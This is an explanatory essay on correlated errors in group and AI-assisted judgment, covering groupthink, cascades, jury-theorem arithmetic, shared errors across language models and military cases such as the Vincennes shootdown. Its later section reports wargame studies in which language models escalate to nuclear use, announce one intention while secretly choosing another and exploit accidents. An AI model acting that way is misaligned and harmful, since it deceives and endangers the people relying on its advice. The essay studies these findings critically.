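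Agreement among nine officers is strong evidence that they are right if each studied different reports and formed his own view. It is weaker evidence if several had doubts but kept quiet for the sake of agreement, which is *groupthink*. It is also weaker if the officers spoke in turn and each repeated the earlier answer because he assumed those before him had good reasons, which economists call an information *cascade*. The same is true if all nine read the same forecast at their own desks and believed it. A *correlated error* is a mistake that several people make together because they share a source, a model or an influence. Groupthink and cascades cause correlated errors, but shared software can also cause them without any social pressure.

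### Janis's theory and the evidence for it

The psychologist Irving Janis set out the idea of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to explain how intelligent advisers could agree on disastrous plans. As Esser (1998) recounts in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis studied American decisions about the Bay of Pigs, North Korea, Pearl Harbor and Vietnam. He contrasted them with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, in which he thought the groups had avoided the problem. The conditions he blamed included a close-knit group, isolation from outsiders and a leader who was not impartial. According to *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter from Montgomery College, these groups could not evaluate contradictory views because their members never expressed them.

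A brigade headquarters at night can easily meet those conditions. Its officers work closely together, and secrecy cuts them off from outsiders. If the colonel mentions early on that she expects a northern crossing, everyone knows which answer she would most readily accept.

Janis's theory of groupthink became famous long before psychologists had tested it properly. His essay became Yale Alumni Magazine's most requested reprint, according to the magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, but Montgomery College counts fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed", because case studies had sometimes supported the theory while experiments gave inconsistent results. Turner and Pratkanis reviewed the research again in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998), and the reference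 publisher EBSCO reports their view that no research had supported Janis's full model. Documents and memoirs that appeared later also fit poorly with his accounts of the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

The Psychologist, a British magazine, quotes Janis as writing in 1989 that a few of his eight symptoms were not enough to show groupthink, and that practically all of them had to be present, along with the conditions that produce them. Few committees would meet that test, and critics doubt that the symptoms occur together as he claimed. People may still keep their doubts from a colonel, but a checklist of symptoms is a poor way to diagnose a staff. It is more useful to find out whether anyone withheld an objection and how many of the nine opinions were formed independently.

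### What nine votes are worth

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the value of separate opinions in 1785. His jury theorem covers a choice between two answers, made by voters who judge independently and are each right more than half the time. The more such voters there are, the closer the majority comes to certainty. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives the formula. For *n* voters, with *n* odd, who are each right with probability *p*:

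P(majority is right) = Σ (*n* choose *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

If the nine officers judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. All nine are wrong only about once in 50,000 times (0.3⁹). If north and south were equally likely to begin with, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are about 2,000 to 1.

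If all nine officers instead adopt the answer of a machine that is right 85 percent of the time, each officer becomes more accurate but the group becomes less so, because its majority is now right 85 percent of the time instead of 90. The officers are also unanimously wrong 15 percent of the time. Since they always agree, their agreement adds no evidence, and the odds that they are right are under 6 to 1, the same as for the machine alone. A colonel who mistook them for nine independent judges would overstate those odds by a factor of more than 300.

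The machine can settle the vote without persuading everybody. If its errors are independent of the officers' own, the figures are:

| Officers who adopt the machine's answer | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 or more | 85% |

One or two officers who pass on the machine's answer improve the group's decision, because they add a better-informed opinion. Once five of the nine do so, they form a majority and the other four no longer affect the result.

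A cascade can do similar damage without a machine, even when nobody fears disapproval or reasons badly. Suppose that the nine officers speak in turn and the first two both say north. The third officer's own reports point south, but if he thinks the others are as reliable as he is, he should say north, because their two opinions outweigh his one. So should everyone after him. The first two are both wrong 9 percent of the time, and then all nine are wrong. In other cases the early speakers disagree and a later pair starts the cascade. Overall, the last officer to speak is wrong about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for a secret majority vote of the same nine.

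Most real groups fall between complete independence and complete copying. Let ρ be the correlation between two advisers' errors, which is 0 if one adviser's mistake says nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number of independent judges as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine advisers at ρ = 0.5 therefore count as 9/5, or 1.8. Ninety advisers would count as just under 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of language models that judge other models' answers.

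The formula describes how much the scatter in the vote shrinks as the group grows, not the chance that the majority is right. Voting can work well despite correlation if the wrong answers differ. With six possible crossing points, if four officers named the right one and the other five each named a different wrong one, the right answer would still get the most votes.

### When the members of a crowd talk

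The theorem suggests that officers should not confer at all. *Collectively Intelligent Teams* (Barberis Canonico, Flathmann and McNeese, 2019) lists independence among four conditions for a wise crowd, along with diverse opinions, decentralised knowledge and a way to combine the answers. It also cites research showing that teams can exaggerate their members' errors, including the tendency to ignore base rates. If a whole staff ignored how rare attacks are, it would overreact to the 98 false alarms in the earlier example.

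People who see one another's estimates can become more alike in their opinions and less accurate as a crowd, according to work by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) cited in Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The same effect could happen quickly in a headquarters where every section sees the others' forecasts on one map.

A large forecasting tournament gave a more encouraging result. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, had more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. The organisers randomly assigned them to bet in prediction markets or to submit probabilities, alone or in teams. Barberis Canonico and colleagues report that the teams beat the markets once statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for habitual over- or underconfidence.

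The teams shared evidence, asked questions and competed with other teams, but each member still submitted their own probabilities. The best forecasters asked many more specific questions than average and shared far more news articles. People therefore seem able to exchange reasons without losing the benefit of separate judgments, at least when somebody scores their forecasts and the scores matter to them, conditions that few staffs work under.

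One of the statistical methods, an *extremizing* algorithm, moves a combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, which would be dangerous with shared software. If five people with different evidence each say 70 percent, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, so the combined forecast should be higher than 70. If all five got the 70 percent from one program, raising it would only create false confidence.

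### Language models that fail together

A commander might try to restore independence by consulting several AI models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether such models differ, using multiple-choice answers from hundreds of them. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

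Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because two accurate models that both give the true answer to a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error. If the rest of the pattern is real, a second model becomes a less useful check as both models improve.

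Later results are mostly consistent with this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the others often outvoted it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models grading other models' output was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the models' errors were independent, and not meaningfully more accurate than the panel's best member. Comparing a vote with the best single model is somewhat unfair to voting, because a user may not know in advance which model will be best.

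*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* reports a case in which voting helped. Three programs identified speakers in city council meetings, using the same underlying model but different inputs. Between 24 and 30 percent of each program's errors were unique to that program, and a majority vote of the three was 87.7 percent accurate, higher than any of them alone.

These tasks are very different from predicting what an enemy will do, but a forecasting test by Spiro is closer. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and compared their probabilities with what had happened. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as usual among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three overestimated the chance that the answer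 would be yes.

His measure may make the models look more alike than they are. He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no false beliefs. Part of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects how hard the events were to predict, though the models' common bias towards yes is a real shared mistake.

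Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than their movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled. Before ChatGPT, human errors across five topics already followed a pattern similar to the models', which Spiro takes as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training data. Five topics are too few to establish this. If he is right, an officer who has never used the software may still share some of its errors.

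### Two exercises at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how two military groups behaved with generative AI in two exercises in July 2025. Both groups had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In the first exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the first recommendation from Donovan, the AI software, so they did not simply follow it. But neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the facilitator thought essential. He said student proposals had tended to omit Taiwan since it became less prominent in the news. The students may therefore have shared an error that came from the news, and the AI did not correct it.

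The second, on 18 July, was a war game about the Pacific for officers on a course for theater army staffs. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, which the players took thirty minutes to realise. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the plan had *anchored* the team, meaning that its members judged later ideas by how far they departed from it. In their view, this delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose.

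The article reports no measurements and describes its evidence as "anecdotal and experiential". It does not give the number of players, compare the team's score with that of a team without AI, or count the proposals players made before and after they saw the plan. A human planner's confident first draft might have anchored the team just as firmly, and the players did eventually find the flaw. The quoted remark came from one person, so it fits automation bias better than groupthink.

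Wilcox and Metcalf conclude more broadly from the Taiwan omission that generative AI is by design incapable of abduction, the kind of reasoning Pfaff hopes it will support. One exercise with a model released in 2024 cannot establish that. But their episodes do give reason to test whether an early AI plan reduces the number of alternatives a staff considers and whether it delays objections.

### Iran Air Flight 655

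A group can also share a mistaken belief while its machine has the correct data. This happened aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the crew's testimony and the data tapes of the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

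The cruiser was then in a gun battle with small Iranian boats and turning so sharply that equipment fell in the control room. An operator who was querying the aircraft's transponder saw a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. His equipment kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, for almost 90 seconds, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another operator put that label on the large display. One officer saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and nobody else challenged the label.

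In the last minute, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own screen showed it climbing. Three others supported him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that it was not clear they had reached this conclusion independently. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on his console, but he passed on the report without checking it. He later said that he had "no reason to doubt them".

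Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor had experienced *scenario fulfillment*, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts information that doesn't fit it. The investigators also allowed that he might simply have confused altitude with range, which was falling.

The captain of the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, made a more independent judgment. He had followed the same aircraft with his own ship's sensors and decided that it was not a threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight for Muslim pilgrims and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing them. The *Vincennes* still fired. The admiral who approved the engagement, on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft, had no usable live data link and relied on the *Vincennes*'s identification, so his approval added no evidence about what the aircraft was.

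The mistake persisted after the shooting, when the ship reported that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one crew member's memory of that figure to the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal corridor.

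The official reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The investigation concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the ship's system. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and an attacker could still have struck from the aircraft's actual altitude. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so even a crew that read it perfectly would have had to judge which it was.

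Janis's theory explains little of what happened on the *Vincennes*. The crew had minutes to decide rather than a series of meetings, and the one officer known to have said the plane might be an airliner did so openly. Everyone started from the same misread code, and later reports then seemed to confirm one another. The crew needed to look at what their computer showed, unlike the Patriot crews in Iraq, who needed better reasons to doubt theirs. The investigators recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large display, which could not show it live at the time. This would have made the computer's data easier to check.

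### Separate estimates before discussion

The colonel could have each of the nine officers write down a probability and the main reason for it before they meet or open the software's forecast. They could then discuss the reasons and revise their estimates separately. This prevents a cascade at the first stage, and doubts are less likely to disappear because they are already on paper. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly want planners to think about a problem before they put it to an AI system. Having junior officers speak first, a common alternative, reduces deference to rank but doesn't prevent cascades, since a lieutenant's answer can start one too.

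The software's answer can then count as a weighted vote, as Silver and colleagues suggested. When advisers err independently and the two possible answers start out equally likely, the best weight for each adviser's vote is the logarithm of the adviser's odds of being right. A machine that is right 85 percent of the time should therefore get about twice the weight of an officer who is right 70 percent of the time. Nine such officers voting separately and a machine with two votes reach the right answer about 94 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent if everyone adopts the machine's answer. This method depends on knowing how accurate everyone is, and it fails if the same decoy trucks fool both the officers and the machine.

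### Using different models

A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. The earlier warning software raised an alarm before 90 percent of attacks and on 10 percent of quiet sector-days. Suppose the headquarters buys a second program with the same record and acts only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the two programs raise about 10 joint false alarms over the 980 quiet sector-days, and 62 percent of all joint alarms are right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they raise about 54 joint false alarms, and only 24 percent of all joint alarms are right. That is still better than the 16 percent for one program, but an officer who assumed independence would be far too confident in the joint alarms.

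A headquarters therefore has to measure shared errors instead of counting suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates how often two models gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them was wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models on four tasks to decide how many must agree before a committee approves something, depending on whether a false acceptance or a false rejection is worse. It also allows the correlation of errors to differ between good and bad cases. In the brigade, for example, two programs might raise false alarms on different quiet nights but miss the same well-hidden attack.

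Both methods need many cases with known answers, which an army facing a new enemy will lack. Varying the evidence may be easier than varying the models. A patrol that listens for engines can catch a mistake that every model makes when analyzing the same drone footage.

### Red teams and a duty to challenge

Some organisations make disagreement part of somebody's job. A *red team* attacks a plan as an enemy or a critic would, and a *challenge function* is a standing arrangement for questioning an organisation's assumptions. Britain's Ministry of Defence encouraged such questioning after the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq War. In its 2018 handbook on planning operations, it invited anyone to make a "reasonable challenge", and in 2022 it set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which uses red teams, war games and outside studies.

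Extending the challenge function to AI would mean training staff to question the software's recommendations and recording who accepted each one and why. Senior officers would have to want the objections, because a red team is useless if nobody listens to it. The team would also need to work closely enough with the planners to be hard to ignore, but not so closely that it risks adopting their assumptions.

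Challengers can also be wrong. In 1976 a group of outside experts called Team B disputed the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power, and the agency revised them. Much of Team B's assessment later proved too alarming. A headquarters should therefore score its red team's objections as it scores forecasts, since a team that objects to every plan doesn't help the commander decide which plans are bad.

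Software could do some of this work. IARPA's REASON programme aims to develop AI that points out weak reasoning in analysts' draft reports and evidence they may have missed. A program could also object to a colonel's preferred plan without the career risk a staff officer would face. However, Kim and colleagues found that a language model used to grade others overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A dissenting program built on the same model as the forecast, or a similar one, may therefore approve the errors the staff most needs to find.

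The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler (2024) are more hopeful, and argue that AI could reduce leaders' misperceptions and help them understand an adversary's fears. At the river, software might notice that the enemy's trucks arrived the day after the brigade moved its own artillery forward, which would suggest that the enemy was preparing to defend himself. A staff that already expects an attack could easily miss this. The *Vincennes* tapes support part of the argument, because the machine had good evidence against what the crew believed, namely the aircraft's altitude. But the machine could measure altitude, while software would have to infer an enemy's fear, partly from human writing that may contain the same misperceptions.

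## When a whole force acts on one wrong prediction

Suppose the colonel's brigade accepts a forecast of a northern crossing on a night when the enemy means to cross in the south, and nobody catches the mistake. In a unified force, the forecast reaches every unit at once. The reserve starts north, the artillery turns its guns, the supply section sends fuel up the northern road, and the drones move to watch the northern bank. Half an hour later, no drone is left over the southern bank, so the brigade has lost its best chance to notice the mistake. The neighbouring brigade's software treats the reserve's march as a sign of trouble in the north and raises its own estimate of the likelihood of a northern crossing.

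### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small faults grow into disasters. He called a system *tightly coupled* when it has little slack, its steps follow one another quickly, and its operators cannot easily isolate a failed part, so a fault in one part reaches the others before anyone can intervene. He thought the danger was greatest when such a system is also complex, with parts that affect one another in ways nobody planned. Sooner or later, he argued, several small failures will combine into an accident, however careful people are. Extra safety devices can make this more likely because they add complexity.

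In an army without shared software, messages take time, and a battalion commander who doubts an order can ask about it while his drivers warm up their engines. A shared forecast saves that time, but it also removes the delay in which somebody might have objected.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires local discretion because only people nearby can see what is going wrong. He doubted that one organisation could provide both.

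Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that some organisations run dangerous, tightly coupled systems for years with few disasters. On US aircraft carriers, for example, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt landings. This is good reason to think that design and training matter. But a carrier's crew at sea lands aircraft almost every day and sees its mistakes immediately. A brigade gets far less practice at acting on forecasts of an enemy's intentions, and it faces an enemy trying to make it fail.

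### Keeping mistakes local

Under mission command, each battalion can interpret events for itself. Suppose a brigade has four battalions, and each misreads the enemy on 10 percent of nights, independently of the others. At least one battalion is then in the wrong place on 34 percent of nights, but all four are wrong on only one night in 10,000. If all four instead follow a single forecast with the same error rate, they are all in the wrong place one night in ten.

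On average, 0.4 battalions a night are misplaced, whether the four battalions judge separately or share one forecast. Neighbours can usually help a single misplaced battalion, but when all four are misplaced, none is in position to help. Suppose the damage therefore grows with the square of the number misplaced, from 1 unit for one battalion to 16 for four. The average damage is then 0.52 units a night with separate judgments and 1.6 with the shared forecast. To do as little harm as separate judgments, the shared forecast would have to be wrong on only about 3 percent of nights instead of 10. This calculation leaves out what the brigade gains by concentrating in the right place. It also treats the battalions' separate errors as independent, though real battalions make some correlated errors even without shared software.

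Armies also have routines for catching misunderstandings before they spread. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a team led by US Army researchers, describe two of them. In a *confirmation briefing*, subordinate commanders restate the mission and their superior's aim. In a *back briefing*, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission and manage the risks. Both give subordinates a chance to raise doubts. Software that sends every unit a forecast and a recommended response within seconds would make it tempting to skip these briefings.

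Poor coordination between units can also kill people. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, according to Madison and colleagues, scattered Marine units and their air support relied on radio without meeting face to face, and an American A-10 attacked Marines by mistake. A shared map of friendly positions might have prevented this. This makes the case for sharing facts about one's own side stronger than the case for sharing a forecast about the enemy.

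### Situations unlike the training data

When Antigonus Gonatas besieged the Greek city of Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them on fire and drove them at his war elephants. The elephants panicked and the siege failed. Antigonus afterwards kept pigs among his elephants. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) uses the story to illustrate that military AI may generalise well within its training but is unlikely to do so outside it. Antigonus's remedy resembles retraining a model after it has failed, which helps in the next battle.

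A model may also repeat history when the situation no longer resembles it. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that in a set of Napoleonic wargames played by language models, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. They call this recitation rather than reasoning. Planning software trained on past exercises might similarly predict the crossing described in the enemy's manuals, even if the enemy had lost half its boats.

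People misjudge new situations too, but officers with different experience are less likely than copies of one model to all make the same mistake. Engineers can make software flag data that differs from its training data, but this works best for obvious differences, such as a new type of vehicle, and may miss ordinary trucks used in a new way.

### Losing the network

A unit that loses its connection still has the last forecast it received, so one battalion might see a 60 percent chance of a northern crossing an hour after the rest of the brigade has lowered its estimate to 20 percent. A staff could limit this problem by giving every forecast an expiry time, after which a disconnected unit would rely on the commander's stated aim and its own observations.

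That only works if the unit has people who can plan without the software. The War on the Rocks article on headquarters staffing argues that AI should let staffs shrink, because a smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and emits fewer signals for the enemy to find. But it also warns that spare people help a headquarters survive a cut link or the loss of a section chief, and that a staff that stops planning by hand may be unable to do so when it must. The article therefore proposes cutting mainly the people who produce information, keeping those with the experience to challenge it, and trying the arrangement in one headquarters first.

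This is sensible for the first few years. After that, the Army may run short of officers who can challenge an estimate, because they usually learn to do so by producing many estimates as juniors.

Average reliability is a poor guide to how much this matters, because the enemy chooses much of the time when the network is down. Even if it works 95 percent of the time, he has every reason to start jamming just before he crosses. Madison and colleagues describe large command-post exercises in which the Army already pits headquarters against a live, free-thinking opponent. Instructors could cut the network halfway through one and compare the staff with another that had never had the software. If the first staff did much worse, it would have lost skill at working without the software.

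Machines that coordinate with one another have the same problem. Feldman and colleagues warn that a drone swarm that loses its communications may start attacking targets that nobody chose or its own members. They recommend mechanisms that detect when a swarm is degrading and disengage the affected weapons.

### Deception, and one model as one weakness

An enemy who could jam the network may prefer to leave it running and feed it false information. War on the Rocks points out that decoys and false signals can mislead a headquarters without any attack on its software, and that a staff with too few analysts may efficiently process the false information. The article adds that Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps, which it argues makes Chinese headquarters an attractive target for deception.

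Deception on this scale doesn't require AI. In 1944 the Allies used invented army units, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main landing would come at the Pas-de-Calais. Many German units stayed there for weeks after the landings in Normandy. The reports seemed to confirm one another, but the Allies had planted all of them. The German command also already thought Calais was the most likely landing site.

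A trick that fools one copy of a shared model will probably fool every copy that receives the same data, whereas a trick that fools one intelligence officer may not fool the next. League and Dawson think a state could better predict an adversary's decisions if it knew which models the adversary used and for what. The damage can continue after the force discovers the trick. Feldman and colleagues expect that if an enemy turned autonomous weapons against their operators, the force would have to withdraw entire systems from combat to examine them. If the affected system were a forecast that every unit used, the whole force would have to manage without it.

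One counterargument is that a common system is easier to test and repair. Testers can run one model hundreds of times in a few hours under controlled conditions, which no group of officers could match. If they find that it misses trucks in barns, engineers can correct every copy, whereas nobody can retrain 4,000 soldiers overnight. Four different models would need roughly four times the testing and might still share many errors.

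This argument is persuasive for faults that testers find before the enemy does. But a central repair can also spread a fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand. An army could update one battalion's software first and keep some patrols and analysts who work without the model. It would then have one well-tested system and somebody likely to notice when that system was wrong.

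### Two sides that forecast each other

The enemy may have forecasting software too, in which case each side's precautions become part of the other's data. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the underlying problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other will, and each knows that the other has the same fear. Schelling asked whether a small initial chance of attack could multiply in this way even between two rational players who understand their predicament.

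Fear of being attacked could give two sides a reason to strike even if neither wants a war. Suppose being struck first would do either side 100 units of harm, starting the war would do it 20, and peace would do none. Each side then does better by striking if it puts the chance of being attacked above 20 percent. At first, each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other has already decided to attack, so both wait. Then each considers that an opponent who has not decided to attack might still do so out of fear, and puts that chance at 15 percent. Each now puts the total chance of being attacked at 10 percent plus 15 percent of the remaining 90, or 23.5 percent, so both have a reason to strike.

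If each side's forces could survive a first strike and hit back, the loss from starting a war might be 90 instead of 20. The threshold would then be 90 percent, and small fears would no longer matter. Strategists influenced by Schelling therefore wanted to protect nuclear missiles in submarines and underground silos. An introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to fire as soon as they received a warning.

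### False alarms that produce real evidence

Suppose that each side's warning system has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any day, and that the alarms are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. Over 90 days it rises to 84 percent. Reducing the daily rate to 0.1 percent would cut the 30-day figure to 6 percent. The assumption of independence is questionable, since both sides may make their systems more sensitive during a crisis.

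If the colonel's side responds to the false alarm by loading its guns and moving its reserve, the enemy's sensors correctly detect this activity. The enemy's software raises its estimate of how likely an attack is, and the enemy responds. The colonel's software then detects that response and counts it as support for the original alarm.

If each response provokes another with probability *r*, a false alarm that draws one response leads on average to 1/(1 − *r*) responses, including the first: two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. Fast, automatic reactions could increase *r*. Software that checked whether the enemy was reacting to friendly forces' movements, as in the earlier artillery example, could lower it.

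On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live US missile-warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. American fighters took off while officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. These sensors could expose the error because the exercise data had not reached them. The officers called off the alert within minutes, but Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, later wrote to President Carter about the danger.

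### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model at a time play all eight invented nations in a 14-day simulation. Each day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three starting situations, including one without any initial conflict. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

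Those models are now several generations old, and the results depended on settings that a user can change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks in ten runs. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their other aims, so a nation that gave up its territory without a fight could have scored well. And because one sentence in the instructions can change a model's behavior this much, whoever wrote that sentence for a unified force would influence the advice every headquarters received.

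*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent included threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never used any of the eight available options for making concessions or surrendering.

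The forecasts often failed when they mattered most. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and expected GPT-5.2 to do no more than stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won. Gemini once noted that an opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but it still forecast only a threat, and the opponent attacked that turn. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios they belonged to. The pattern is still worrying for users of forecasts, because a prediction that the enemy will attack before dawn also sets a deadline.

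Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that player was told it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. Some models treated their own accident as an opportunity, reasoning that the opponent would now think them more willing to take risks. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times after an accident changed a less aggressive choice to the maximum one.

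League and Dawson got a different result when they let models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In a border dispute between two nuclear powers, the models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves caused the different result. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model to find out.

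The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, used single questions instead of games. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Every model actually used them in less than 2 percent of answers. The average rate of nuclear answers was 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect those countries' real policies.

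The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, two headquarters trying to act as one will get conflicting advice 32 percent of the time when each asks once. Sending both the same answer would remove the conflict, but the whole force would then be acting on one randomly drawn answer.

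None of these simulations closely resembles a headquarters, because they include no staff officers, lawyers or people who fear for their families. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games played only by language models show how the models behave, not how people would handle a crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because they learned from a literature full of threats and deterrence, including official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson accept that such games reveal more about models than about people, but think the models are worth studying because people and AI may make decisions together in the future.

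Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models were more aggressive than 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Both they and Payne tested GPT-5.2 but got different results, which suggests that the design of a test matters at least as much as the model. The studies are good evidence that advice can change with a deadline, a goal or a second attempt, but poor evidence of how often a real staff would follow it.

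### How better warning can calm a crisis

Software that reduces false alarms could also prevent a war. A leader who trusts her warning system can wait, because she expects to detect an attack in time to respond. If each side relied on one sensor with a 1 percent daily rate of false alarms, the chance of a false alarm on either side in 30 days would be 45 percent. It would fall to 0.6 percent if each side required alarms from two independent sensors instead of one. This would also raise the risk of missing a real attack.

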